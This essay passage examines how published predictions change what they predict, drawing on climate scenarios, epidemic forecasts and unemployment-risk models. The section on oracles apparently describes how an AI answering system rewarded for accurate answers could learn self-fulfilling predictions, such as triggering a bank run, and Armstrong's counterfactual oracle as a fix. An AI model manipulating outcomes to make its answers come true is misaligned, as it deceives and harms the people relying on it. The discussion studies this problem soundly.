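The Imperial team compared policies that governments already knew how to carry out. Climate modellers face a different criticism, which is that they helped make a barely tested technology a normal part of government plans.

*Integrated assessment models* combine simple descriptions of the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Researchers set a limit on warming, and many of the models calculate the cheapest way to stay within it. In the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed in 2014, this usually included removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale later this century. The main method, which then existed only at a very small scale, was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with a good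 chance of staying below 2°C relied on removing more carbon dioxide than the world emits.

The models favour late removal partly because they *discount* future costs, counting a cost as smaller the later it is paid. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removal that costs $100 in 60 years counts as only about $5 today. Cutting the same emissions now for $50 looks about ten times as expensive. The result depends on the discount rate and on the assumption that the technology will work at the expected price.

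Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, argued in 2018 that climate scenarios helped make large-scale removal of carbon dioxide seem a legitimate and even necessary policy option. In 2016 the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called relying on removal a gamble, because if the technology fails, the world will already have emitted the carbon dioxide. On this view, the projections let governments endorse ambitious targets while putting off unpopular emissions cuts.

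Modellers reply that governments had asked them how the world could still meet a strict target after decades of rising emissions. Ottmar Edenhofer and Jan Minx compared scientists who assess policy to mapmakers, who show several routes and leave the choice to the navigators. A scenario with a lot of carbon removal shows what the target would require under certain assumptions, and is not a recommendation of those assumptions. Modellers also responded to the criticism by developing other scenarios. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published one that limits warming to 1.5°C through much lower energy use, without capturing and storing carbon from power plants or industry, and Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues showed how changes in diet and lifestyle could greatly reduce the need for removal.

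The reply is convincing about what each scenario means, but less convincing about the collection as a whole. Policymakers using the collection can choose only among the scenarios it contains, and for years most published scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C relied on the same approach. The 2018 scenarios also show that alternatives had been missing partly because of what modellers had chosen to explore.

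Many governments now have net-zero targets and plan to use some carbon removal to balance emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from farming and aviation. Any net-zero target would require some removal for that reason, even without integrated assessment models. If the models' scenarios changed government policy, they more likely affected how much removal governments plan for and how soon governments expect to stop burning fossil fuels.

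### Why influence is hard to prove

Measuring a projection's effect on policy requires comparing what the government did with what it would have done if nobody had published the projection. For Britain in March 2020, we can observe only what the government did.

Testimony from the people involved is of limited help in judging how much a prediction influenced policy. A minister who says she followed the science may be sharing the blame for an unpopular decision, while one who says she had already made up her mind may be claiming credit for it. Modellers also have an interest in seeming more influential if the policy turned out well and less influential if it turned out badly.

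A projection's effect on the public is similarly hard to isolate. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that people may stay at home because they have read a projection or because they know that infections are rising, and they often learn of both from the same news report. An experiment could show the Imperial graph to some people and not to others, but it would measure only their immediate response.

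An inaccurate prediction does not by itself show that the prediction changed behaviour. If a modeller forecasts 100,000 deaths and 20,000 people die, the forecast may have frightened people into taking precautions that saved 80,000 lives, or the model may have been wrong by a factor of five. If modellers can always choose the first explanation, an overestimate will never count against their models. One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether people's movements changed soon after publication, and whether they changed more in places where the forecast received more coverage.

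Van Basshuysen and colleagues nevertheless think it reasonable to count a model's beneficial influence in its favour. They compare modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. If he changes his habits and survives, nobody calls her incompetent. The comparison works because the doctor has good independent evidence that smoking kills, and because she made clear that her prediction depended on his habits. A forecaster who predicted the patient's death without mentioning his habits would deserve less credit.

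They also insist that modellers should not build or choose a model for the effect it will have. Someone who doubles the projected deaths to frighten people into staying at home makes a decision that belongs to the public and its representatives, and people who discover the exaggeration will have good reason to ignore the next warning. But a modeller who knows that an honest figure will change behaviour still has to decide what to publish.

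## Ways of predicting when the prediction has an influence

A modeller who expects her prediction to affect the outcome can respond in five main ways. The asthmatics with pneumonia show how much the choice can matter. In the earlier invented figures, 20% of them die at home, 4% die in intensive care, and 4.8% die overall because hospitals admit nearly all of them. Now suppose the doctors start to rely on a published risk figure. They admit no asthmatics if the figure is 0%, all of them if it is 20% or more, and a proportional share in between. If the modeller publishes a risk of p, up to 20%, the actual death rate will be

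20% − 0.8p

| Response | What the modeller publishes | Death rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Predict for a world where nobody reads the prediction | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Publish the number that comes true | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Weigh the harm of errors | A figure that leans towards the safer error | Depends on how far it leans |
| Choose the prediction with the best results | 20% or more | 4% |
| Publish a projection for each option | 20% at home, 4% in intensive care | 4%, if the doctors act on both figures |

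### Predicting for a world where nobody reads the answer

The simplest way to stop a prediction from influencing anything is to keep it secret, but then nobody can use it. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) discusses a design of his intended to avoid the influence while still giving people an answer. An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. If its designers reward it for answers that come true, it may learn to give answers that make themselves true. For example, "this bank will fail" is a safe prediction if publishing it will start a run on the bank.

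Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer people can check later, such as what share of hospital beds flu patients will fill next month.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. Occasionally, a random device erases the answer before anyone reads it.
4. If the device erases the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle earns nothing for it.

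Only unread answers earn a reward, so the oracle does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) concludes that the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies then vanishes. Armstrong's later version has no reward and simply predicts on the assumption that an erasure has happened. If e stands for the erasure, h for the history so far and o for the next observation, a well-designed set-up has

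P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. In words, once the device has erased the prediction, it makes no difference what the prediction was.

In the earlier flu example, patients would fill 60% of beds if nobody took precautions, and the forecast that came true after publication was 40%. A counterfactual oracle would predict 60%. Armstrong suggests comparing the two kinds of forecast to see how much influence a prediction could have, which here is 20 percentage points.

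How useful the oracle's answers are depends on the checks people make after an erasure. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the device erases the answer. Similarly, a government asking what a tax would do would have to introduce the tax after an erasure. People also need to avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

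*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so anyone who reads it is no longer in that world. When the agency publishes a prediction that flu patients will fill 60% of beds, people take precautions and the patients fill only 30%. That may be welcome, because people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent what they predict, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. But a hospital that hired enough staff for 60% would have hired too many.

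Another problem for choosing a policy is that the answer is still a forecast, not a projection. For the asthmatics, the oracle would predict 4.8%, as an ordinary risk model does. The doctors would then admit only 24% of asthmatics, and 16.2% would die. Armstrong designed his device to remove a reason to manipulate people, and it does, but people can still misread its answer.

### Publishing the number that comes true

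The philosopher Donal Khosrowi uses the term *endogenising* for building people's reaction to a prediction into the model. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, writes a simple version for an epidemic. Leaving out random error, it is

I(t) = F(t) + P(I(t + 1))

where I(t) is the number of new infections at time t, F(t) covers the virus and its environment, and P is the effect of people's reaction to the number predicted for the next period. The modeller then looks for a fixed point, as in the flu example.

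Accounting for a prediction's own influence is the right approach for people who have to adapt to an outcome they can't control. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. If most drivers follow it onto the same side road, the road jams and the prediction is wrong. A driver wants to know how long the journey will take after everyone else has seen the app's prediction.

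Publishing the prediction that will come true works badly when the prediction is supposed to guide a decision. For the asthmatics, that prediction solves p = 20% − 0.8p, which gives 11.1%. If the modeller publishes this figure, the doctors admit about 56% of the asthmatics, and 11.1% of all the asthmatics die. The forecast is accurate, but the death rate is more than twice what it was before. If she publishes 20% instead, the forecast is wrong by 16 points, but about seven more asthmatics in every 100 survive.

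Zezulka and Genin make the same point with a story about gamblers who bet on which patients will die. Once doctors use the bets to decide whom to admit, the gamblers can keep winning only by giving asthmatics a middling risk and hoping that confused doctors will produce middling results. Khosrowi objects that a modeller who builds a prediction's influence into the model is also choosing an outcome, even though the choice seems purely scientific. This is clearer when any of several predictions would come true if made, as with a possible bank run. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* calls choosing among such answers "an act".

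Ortmann adds some practical objections. The modeller may lack data on how people react, a more complicated model is not always more useful, and publishing the new model may change behaviour again. The last objection applies only if the modeller has misjudged the reaction, because a forecast that is a fixed point already accounts for the effect of its own publication. But this will often happen, because people's reactions to forecasts are hard to observe.

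### Weighing the harm of errors

Another approach comes from an older debate in the philosophy of science. Evidence almost never settles a question, so anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis risks being wrong. This is called *inductive risk*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists therefore have to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. Carl Hempel made a similar argument in 1960, and in 2000 Heather Douglas extended it to choices of method.

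Suppose a modeller has to label each pneumonia patient "safe to send home" or "not safe", and that wrongly labelling a patient safe is nine times as bad as wrongly labelling one unsafe. She should call a patient safe only if his risk of dying at home is below 10%. If the first mistake were 99 times as bad, the limit would be 1%, even though the evidence about the patient would be the same.

This requires the modeller to know how people will use her prediction. Zezulka and Genin give the example of a woman whose caring duties prevent her from moving for work. If the employment office reserves training for people at moderate risk, overestimating her risk could deprive her of a place. If the office trains people at the highest risk first, underestimating her risk could do the same. While officials are still debating the rule, the modeller can't tell which mistake to guard against. The philosopher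 Richard Jeffrey raised a similar problem in 1956, when he argued that a scientific law has too many uses for anyone to say how much harm wrongly accepting it would do.

Knowing the rule doesn't help a modeller with harmful predictions that turn out to be accurate. If she publishes a predicted death rate of 11.1% for the asthmatics and 11.1% die, there is no error whose harm she could weigh. Hempel saw no reason to guard against the consequences of accepting a true hypothesis, and Douglas says that scientists should not slant an accurate claim because of its likely effects. But Zezulka and Genin note that Douglas limits her account to the natural sciences, partly because predictions about people can change what people do. The objection therefore shows that her account doesn't cover these cases, but doesn't refute it.

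### Choosing the prediction with the best results

A modeller who also weighs the consequences of accurate predictions is close to choosing whichever prediction does the most good. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, which Zezulka and Genin quote, Juan Perdomo suggests that if predictions shape outcomes, one aim might be to "actively steer them towards socially desirable targets". The argument has some force, because if a risk figure of 20% gets every asthmatic into intensive care, it seems callous to publish a more accurate 11.1% and let more of them die.

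Steering requires a lot of knowledge. An agency that wants a forecast that comes true can publish one, see what happens and adjust. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to find the forecast with the smallest errors overall, the agency has to know what every possible forecast would lead to. The same is true of finding the forecast that does the most good.

People may also notice that predictions are being used to steer them. Zezulka and Genin invent a case in which caseworkers in Graz give the best courses to people at moderate risk. The modellers want to narrow the gap between men and women, so they start labelling more unemployed women as moderate risks. This works at first, but then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted and suspect that the modellers are understating the risks. They begin to reserve places for people with low scores, who are more often men, which works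 against the modellers' goal.

The story is plausible, but it is not backed by data on how quickly real caseworkers notice such changes or how they respond. A single exaggerated warning might well succeed. A second objection, which applies even if nobody notices, is that someone has to decide which outcome is desirable before modellers can steer towards it, and officials are often arguing about exactly that.

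Modellers can avoid the deception by openly recommending decisions. In *policy learning*, an algorithm takes a stated goal and directly produces a rule for who should get training. In *decision-focused learning*, the algorithm still produces predictions, but its designers train it for good decisions rather than accuracy. It may then push patients' risk scores well above or well below the cut-off for admission, so doctors get a clear signal but can't tell a borderline patient from an urgent one. Similarly, a list of the 100 best candidates for training doesn't show whether the 101st would have gained almost as much.

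Ortmann defends steering in some cases. He sees little wrong with it when it is open, as when a government asks economists to design an auction and they use a model to shape how people bid. More controversially, he also defends undisclosed steering by scientists when a model in use is already doing harm. His example is the "tragedy of the commons" model of climate change, in which every country gains by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec has suggested that governments that believe this model may give up on cooperation and so make it true. Scientists can keep using the model, stop making predictions or switch to another model. Each choice affects people, and scientists can't ask all of them for consent. Ortmann concludes that scientists are justified in making one of these choices on other people's behalf.

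This shows that the scientists cannot avoid having an influence, but it does not show that they may hide their reasons. If the model leaves out its own effect on cooperation, they can replace it and explain that it was incomplete. Ortmann replies that such an explanation would seem out of place in a short summary for policymakers. This is a weak objection, since a sentence or two would often be enough.

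Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. On their view, scientists should say what would happen under various conditions and let others weigh the costs and benefits.

### Publishing a projection for each policy

The case for this last approach has the following steps:

1. The person deciding wants to compare what would happen under each policy.
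2. Accurate projections of Y(0), Y(1) and so on give her that comparison.
3. Publishing the projections may change which policy she chooses, but it does not change what each policy would do.
4. Projections that were accurate before publication are therefore still accurate afterwards, whatever she chooses.
5. The modeller can therefore publish her best estimates without allowing for anyone's reaction or favouring any result.

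The first premise holds when someone is choosing between policies, not just preparing for the outcome. Whether the second holds depends on the estimation methods, whose record is often mixed. If all three premises hold, the modeller has a big advantage. For the asthmatics, she can publish 20% and 4% without knowing the formula for how doctors react, which she would need for either endogenising or steering.

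The argument depends most on the third premise. Zezulka and Genin identify two ways it could fail. A projection might change the treatment, for example if doctors read that a patient will do well in hospital and take less care of him. It might also change the treatment's effect, for example if a patient overhears an alarming figure and responds less well. They think both problems are usually small when the people who decide on the treatment do not deliver it, and when the projections stay private or are communicated tactfully.

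That is reasonable for an employment office, where a caseworker assigns a course and someone else teaches it. It is less certain in a small hospital, where the same doctor may both admit and treat a patient. In national politics both conditions usually fail, since governments carry out many of the policies they choose and anyone can read the projections.

### When publication changes what the policies would do

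Suppose a government is considering raising its tax on investment profits from 20% to 30% next year. People normally sell assets at a total profit of £100 billion a year. Economists expect the higher rate to reduce this to £90 billion, so revenue next year would be £27 billion with the rise and £20 billion without it. The government publishes these projections six months before the decision. In case the rate rises, investors bring forward sales with £30 billion of profit and pay the present rate. The table shows revenue over both years.

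| Revenue over two years | Investors get no warning | Government publishes projections first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate at 20% | £40 billion | £40 billion |
| Raise it to 30% | £47 billion | £44 billion |

This is a second-order performative effect, because publication has reduced the benefit of the rise from £7 billion to £4 billion. Both projections for next year alone are also wrong, since revenue will be £18 billion with the rise and £14 billion if the government drops the idea. The government might also react to the early sales by starting the new rate sooner, which would change the policy. But raising the rate still brings in more money, so a government that wanted revenue would make the same choice whichever column it used.

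Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly projects that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. Publicity about the projection makes customers nervous, and now withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run. The projection is still strictly true, since withdrawals by 10% would also start one. But people would naturally infer from it that the bank is safe as long as fewer than 10% withdraw, and that is now false.

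Ortmann's projection is about what customers do, which no single person decides. A regulator's choice is a closer test of the third premise. In this invented example, the regulator can either wait or guarantee all deposits.

| Chance that the bank fails | Projections stay private | Regulator publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 60% |
| Guarantee all deposits | 1% | 2% |

Suppose the guarantee is so expensive that she thinks it worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 20 points. If the projections stay private, the guarantee lowers the chance by 9 points, so she should wait. If she publishes them, it lowers the chance by 58 points, so she should guarantee the deposits. If she published the figures in the first column and acted on them, she would wait, and the bank would probably fail.

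An epidemic could resemble either case. In the earlier lockdown example, publishing the prediction cut the lockdown's benefit by a quarter, from 1.44 fewer new infections per case to 1.08, but did not change which policy was better. Ortmann cites work by Friedman and colleagues on COVID-19 models that projected exponential growth when actual growth was often only linear. Friedman and colleagues attributed much of the difference to people reacting to published predictions, though people may also have been reacting to rising deaths. Ortmann does not decide whether epidemic projections are more like his bank example or a doctor's advice to a patient, which stays true whether or not the patient takes it.

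The third premise is therefore more plausible for some projections than for others. *Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that a prediction's power to change its subject depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. A warning that a bank will fail has little power if few people see it and fewer believe it, but the same warning from a central bank could start a run within hours.

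### Treating the announcement as part of the policy

If publication changes the policies' effects, a modeller can treat the announcement as part of each option. Let a be the policy and m the announcement, which could be saying nothing, naming the recommended policy, or publishing all the projections. The outcome is then Y(a, m) instead of Y(a). In the tax and bank tables, the rows are values of a and the columns are values of m. The projections are accurate again because each describes what would happen under one policy after one announcement.

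There is a complication when m includes the projections themselves. Each published figure then has to be what would happen under its policy after people have read all the figures:

published figure for a = Y(a, m), for every policy a

The modeller again looks for predictions that will come true, but she finds one for each policy, so she does not have to guess which policy the government will choose. She therefore avoids the middling 11.1% for the asthmatics, which came true only because the doctors treated some patients and not others. In the tax example, these predictions are easy to find if investors react to the news of a possible rise and not to the revenue figures. The government can then publish £40 billion and £44 billion, and each figure will be right for its policy.

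There may be more than one set of figures for the bank that would come true if announced, including a calm one and a panicked one. The modeller can't use accuracy to choose between them. Deciding which to announce is therefore a policy decision, and the regulator should make it because she has to answer for the result.

The repair is also expensive in data. Past records may show what happened under different policies, but they rarely show the same policy with and without a published projection. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study the simpler problem of finding out whether a prediction affects an outcome at all. Their method assigns one of two predictions to each person at random and compares the results. In the simplest case, the number of people needed in each group is about

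N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where α₀ and α₁ are the chances of the outcome after each prediction, and 3.841 is the cut-off for the usual 5% significance test. Suppose that 40% of people become long-term unemployed after a low-risk prediction. If a high-risk prediction changes this to 60%, N is 48. If it changes it to 35%, N is about 720, and if it changes it to 39%, N is over 18,000. Even these are minimum figures, because with groups of this size the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the groups would have to be about twice as large.

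Estimating Y(a, m) takes even more data. To find out whether an announcement changes the benefit of training by 5 points, researchers need four groups, made up of trained and untrained people with and without the announcement. They need roughly four times as many people in total as for a comparison of two groups. Randomly telling unemployed people that they are at high risk could also do harm, which is one reason to keep such experiments small.

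An experiment of this kind is usually impossible for national announcements because everyone sees the same news. An easier option is to work out how strong the reaction would have to be to change the decision. In the tax example, each £10 billion of profit that investors bring forward reduces the gain from the higher rate by £1 billion. The rise still brings in more money unless they bring forward over £70 billion, so the government does not need a precise estimate of the reaction. The regulator has no such room for error, because her best policy depends on whether customers panic. She can keep the projections private, but then customers and taxpayers cannot check her reasons for the decision.

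## The argument that projections can serve people with different values

People who see a government's projections may want different things from its policy. Zezulka and Genin argue that a good prediction should help all of them, and they propose two criteria. A prediction is *decision-supportive* for someone if it lets her accurately judge the options by her own goals and values. It is *discourse-supportive* for a group if it lets each member judge all the group's options by her own goals and values and by those of the others. Their thesis is that accurate projections meet both criteria and can therefore serve as public reasons.

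### Public reasons and two kinds of consensus

A *public reason*, a term from political philosophers such as John Rawls, is one that everyone in the debate can accept as a valid consideration and a plausible basis for agreeing to the policy. A training policy gives places to some people and refuses them to others, including people who voted against it. On a broadly liberal view, the government owes all of them a justification they can take seriously. "My religion requires it" means little to someone of another religion, but almost everyone would give some weight to "It would keep 25 more people out of long-term unemployment", even if they think other things matter more.

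Zezulka and Genin take the idea of a *strong consensus* from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People reach one when they all endorse a policy for the same reasons. In a *weak consensus* they endorse it for different reasons, each of which the others accept as relevant. One councillor might support a training scheme because it saves money, and another because it helps people in trouble. A weak consensus is more than a bargain, in which the second councillor might vote for the scheme in return for a new road in her district, without any shared view of what counts in the scheme's favour. Zezulka and Genin think a weak consensus is the most that a heated policy debate is likely to produce.

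### Hawks, doves and a third worker

Zezulka and Genin imagine a dispute at the employment office. *Hawks* want training places to go to the people they would help most, while *doves* want them to go to the people who would be worst off without them. The hawks also hold a factual belief, which may be false, that training would be wasted on people at the highest risk.

Worker A gains more from training than Worker B and would also be worse off without it, so hawks and doves should both choose her. They reach a weak consensus that they would have missed if they had relied on the workers' forecasts. Zezulka and Genin's Swiss estimates suggest a similar result for a whole employment service.

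Now add Worker C, whose risk is 70% without training and 65% with it.

| | Risk without training | Risk with training | Reduction | Hawks' order | Doves' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 60% | 35% | 25 points | 1st | 2nd |
| Worker B | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 2nd | 3rd |
| Worker C | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 3rd | 1st |

If there is only one place, hawks still choose A but doves choose C. Both sides can now see from the projections that training lowers C's risk by 5 points and A's by 25, but no projection can settle whether benefit or need should decide who gets the place. Suppose the office has 100 people like each of the three, and 100 places. If it trains the As, 145 of the 300 will become long-term unemployed, and if it trains the Cs, 165 will. The doves' choice therefore leaves 20 more people long-term unemployed, while the hawks' choice gives no help to the people at the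 highest risk.

Doves may disagree about what to choose after seeing these figures. Some believe that the worst-off always come first, and they will still choose C. Others only give extra weight to people at high risk, so their choice depends on how much. A dove would have to value each point for C five times as much as a point for A for the two choices to be equal. One who values it twice as much will side with the hawks in this case without having changed her values.

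The two sides can also look for a compromise by dividing the 100 places.

| Places for As | Places for Cs | As who avoid long-term unemployment because of training | Cs who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

No row is better than another for both groups. Economists call such a set of options the *Pareto frontier*, where any change of policy that helps one group hurts another. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method that estimates this frontier from data before anyone decides how much weight each group should get.

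Conflicts like the one over C do occur. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and found a tension between helping the most deprived households and helping those who would benefit most. Choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences.

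### What a ranked list leaves out

Suppose that instead of projections, hawks and doves each get a list of 100 names from software designed for their own goal. The hawks' list contains the people who would gain most from training, and the doves' list contains those who would be worst off without it. Zezulka and Genin describe two caseworkers, Harry the hawk and Doris the dove, who disagree about Wallace, a man on Doris's list but not on Harry's.

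Harry says that training Wallace would be a waste, but he can infer from his list only that at least 100 people would gain more. If each of them would gain 26 points, giving Wallace a place would lower the total gain by one point if he is like A, or by 21 if he is like C. The lists would be the same either way. Doris cannot tell from hers whether training would help Wallace at all.

Each list is decision-supportive for the side whose goal it serves, but neither is discourse-supportive, because neither caseworker can work out how bad the other's choice would be by Doris's standards or Harry's. If Doris knew both of Wallace's risks, she could say either that even Harry should support giving Wallace a place, or that she would struggle to justify it to Harry.

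Zezulka and Genin also think that such arguments make caseworkers better at their jobs. They draw on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that an office works best with a mixture of moral outlooks, and they doubt that any algorithm can handle every hard case. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, none of 160 modelling approaches was very accurate for outcomes such as school grades, and all of them made errors on the same families. That supports leaving caseworkers some discretion, but it also raises a problem for Zezulka and Genin, because modellers who cannot predict what will happen to a particular family will probably find it even harder to predict what would happen to it under each of several policies. Projections for groups of similar people are easier to defend.

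### One model for many goals

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) asked whether one model could guide people with many different goals, including opposite ones. They call such a model a *performative omnipredictor*. It gives a probability of the outcome, p(x, d), for each person x and possible decision d, which amounts to estimating a potential outcome.

Each participant expresses her values as a *loss function*, ℓ(x, d, y), a number for how bad it is if person x gets decision d and then has outcome y. A hawk might count 1 for every person who becomes long-term unemployed. A dove might count 5 if the person belongs to a disadvantaged group and 1 otherwise. For each person, the participant picks the decision with the lowest expected loss according to the model, which gives her a rule, f. The model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function on an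 agreed list,

average real loss under f ≤ lowest average real loss under any rule on a comparison list + ε

where ε is a small margin of error. In other words, anyone on the list can act as if the model were true and do almost as well, by her own standards, as with the best of the comparison rules.

Kim and Perdomo build such a model by repeated checking. They start with a crude model and data from a trial that assigned decisions at random. For each rule and each loss function, they compare the model's predicted average loss with the average loss in the trial, and they correct the model wherever the two are too far apart. They also check the rules that the model recommends. Suppose every predicted loss is now within 1 point of the loss in the trial. The rule recommended for Harry has the lowest predicted loss for him. That prediction can be at most 1 point too low, and the prediction for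 any other rule can be at most 1 point too high, so the recommended rule can be at most 2 points worse for him than the best alternative.

In an example adapted from the paper, a course raises young workers' chances of finding a job from 30% to 70% but lowers older workers' chances from 70% to 30%. A simple statistical model with terms for age and the course, but not for their combination, predicts 50% for everyone. This prediction is correct on average but useless to both hawks and doves. The checks would expose the error because the model predicts that 50% will find jobs under the rule "train only the young", but 70% do in the trial.

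The guarantee covers any list of loss functions with an upper limit, and the trial does not have to be much larger if the list is longer. But it has several restrictions:

- Kim and Perdomo prove it for outcomes with two values, such as employed or not.
- A loss function scores one person at a time. It cannot directly express a goal that depends on everyone's results together, such as making the final gap between two groups as small as possible.
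- One person's training must not affect another's prospects, so the guarantee fails if graduates simply take jobs from other applicants.
- The data must come from a randomised trial. Zezulka and Genin think ordinary records will probably turn out to be enough, but Kim and Perdomo leave that question open.

Zezulka and Genin regard omnipredictors as proof that discourse-supportive predictions are feasible. A model that only gave each side near-optimal advice would be decision-supportive but not discourse-supportive, so their claim depends on the checks, which let Doris estimate how badly any rule on the comparison list would do by her standards. The checks leave a small gap because the rule that the model recommends to Harry may not be on that list, and Kim and Perdomo check it only against Harry's own loss function. A modeller could presumably check it against Doris's too.

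Scarcity is a bigger difficulty. If the office trains everyone whose predicted gain is above 10 points, the total could exceed 100. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, explain that deciding each case from that person's prediction alone cannot in general keep to a budget, because it ignores everyone else. In their method, the office treats the predictions as true and solves the allocation for the whole population at once. It can add a budget or a fairness rule later, as long as the modellers knew beforehand which groups the rule would refer to. But they assume that decisions do not change outcomes, so an employment office could not rely on their method until someone combined it with Kim and Perdomo's.

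### Who chooses the outcomes and the options?

Zezulka and Genin present their proposal as a version of the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should not influence scientific findings. Vredenburgh argues that no one can judge an algorithm by accuracy alone, because algorithms always have values built into them. Zezulka and Genin answer that this problem is worse for forecasts than for projections, since a forecast assumes that past policy will continue and makes that policy's results look like facts of nature. The comparison seems right, but projections could be better than forecasts and still favour one side.

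One way they could do so is through the choice of what to model. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Hawks and doves agreed on A only because the first table left out C. It might also be better for them to argue about the number of places. With 200 places they would agree to train the As and argue only about the Bs and Cs, and with 300 they would have nothing to argue about. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about cash transfers in Ethiopia, where the planner can reach more households, pay each one more, or collect better data on who is poor. A study that compares two ways of ranking households for a fixed number of payments includes none of these options.

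Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes the same kind of power on a smaller scale. Some software tells people how to reverse a decision against them. It might tell a rejected immigrant to have more money in the bank. Whoever decides which changes to mention influences how the applicant lives, and the applicant cannot see what the software left out. This is advice about satisfying an algorithm, though, not a projection of what a policy would do.

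The obvious remedy is to let participants add outcomes and policies, and to run the model again when they object. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) would have participants first agree on the rules of discussion, and work out together what counts as an impact. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) discusses having advisers actively look for counter-arguments, including from outsiders and marginalised people. Such methods would have given someone the chance to ask about C. But they also shift some power from the modellers to the people who take part, and participants can't ask for a policy they haven't thought of. A weak consensus is therefore always provisional, because people may no longer agree once another option is added.

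### Judgements inside the numbers

Even a simple category such as "unemployed" requires judgement. An official has to decide whether it includes a woman who has stopped looking for work to care for her father, and whether a man who finds a six-week job has stopped being unemployed. These choices can change the result. Suppose 20 of A's 25 points come from jobs that last only a few weeks, while all of C's 5 points come from permanent jobs. If only permanent jobs count, training helps A and C equally, and the hawks no longer have a reason to prefer A.

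Edenhofer and Kowarsch give "efficiency", "vulnerability", "risk" and "development" as examples of words that both describe and evaluate. Following the philosophers John Dewey and Hilary Putnam, they conclude that there are no facts without values. A weaker conclusion seems more accurate for policy purposes. Choosing to measure 12 months without work is a value judgement, but once everyone knows the definition, the claim that A's risk would be 35% is true or false regardless of anyone's politics. Participants still have to agree that the measure matters. If they don't, modellers can report several measures, such as permanent jobs, earnings and hours of unpaid care.

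Adding up effects across time or across people also requires value judgements. Suppose a nursery programme costs £5,000 per child and brings in £10,000 of extra tax 20 years later. If the government discounts future money at 1% a year, the £10,000 counts as about £8,200 today and the programme is worth its cost. At 5% it counts as about £3,800, which is less than the programme costs. A modeller who publishes only the net benefit has chosen the discount rate for her readers. She could instead publish the amounts and the dates, and add that the programme pays for itself at any rate below about 3.5%.

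Applying a different discount rate is harder when the rate helps determine the policy itself, as it does in many climate models. If a reader prefers a lower rate, the modellers have to rerun the whole search for the cheapest policy, because redoing the sum at the end is not enough.

They also cannot avoid some adding up. Five policies, ten social groups, four outcomes and 20 years make 4,000 figures, and whoever summarises them will have to decide what to emphasise. One solution is to show how the answer changes with the weight given to each consideration. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) did this for combinations of policies against harms from AI, varying the weight given to cost, to the views of public participants and to the reduction of harm. They suggest that the resulting range of options could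 be a starting point for deliberation. Their scores for harm came from a language model's assessment of how much each policy would seem to help, so the exercise compares judgements about policies more than it projects the policies' effects.

### People who do not judge by results

Some people would give the training place to whoever has paid into the insurance fund longest. Others would draw lots because they think every unemployed person has an equal claim. Still others care most about how the government treats people while it decides. Pamuk discusses the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, which used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the government did not show the students its evidence. Someone who thinks people have a right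 to see the evidence against them would not change her mind about the policy after reading a projection of how many attacks it would prevent.

Zezulka and Genin can reply that a weak consensus does not require everyone to care only about results. A supporter of the lottery can agree that 25 points is a relevant consideration and still think fairness matters more. She can also use the projections to see how many fewer people her lottery would help. If 100 places were shared at random among the As, Bs and Cs, training would keep an average of 15 people out of long-term unemployment, compared with 25 if all the places went to the As. But no such figure is relevant to someone who holds that a right admits no exceptions, and a projection cannot be a public reason on that question.

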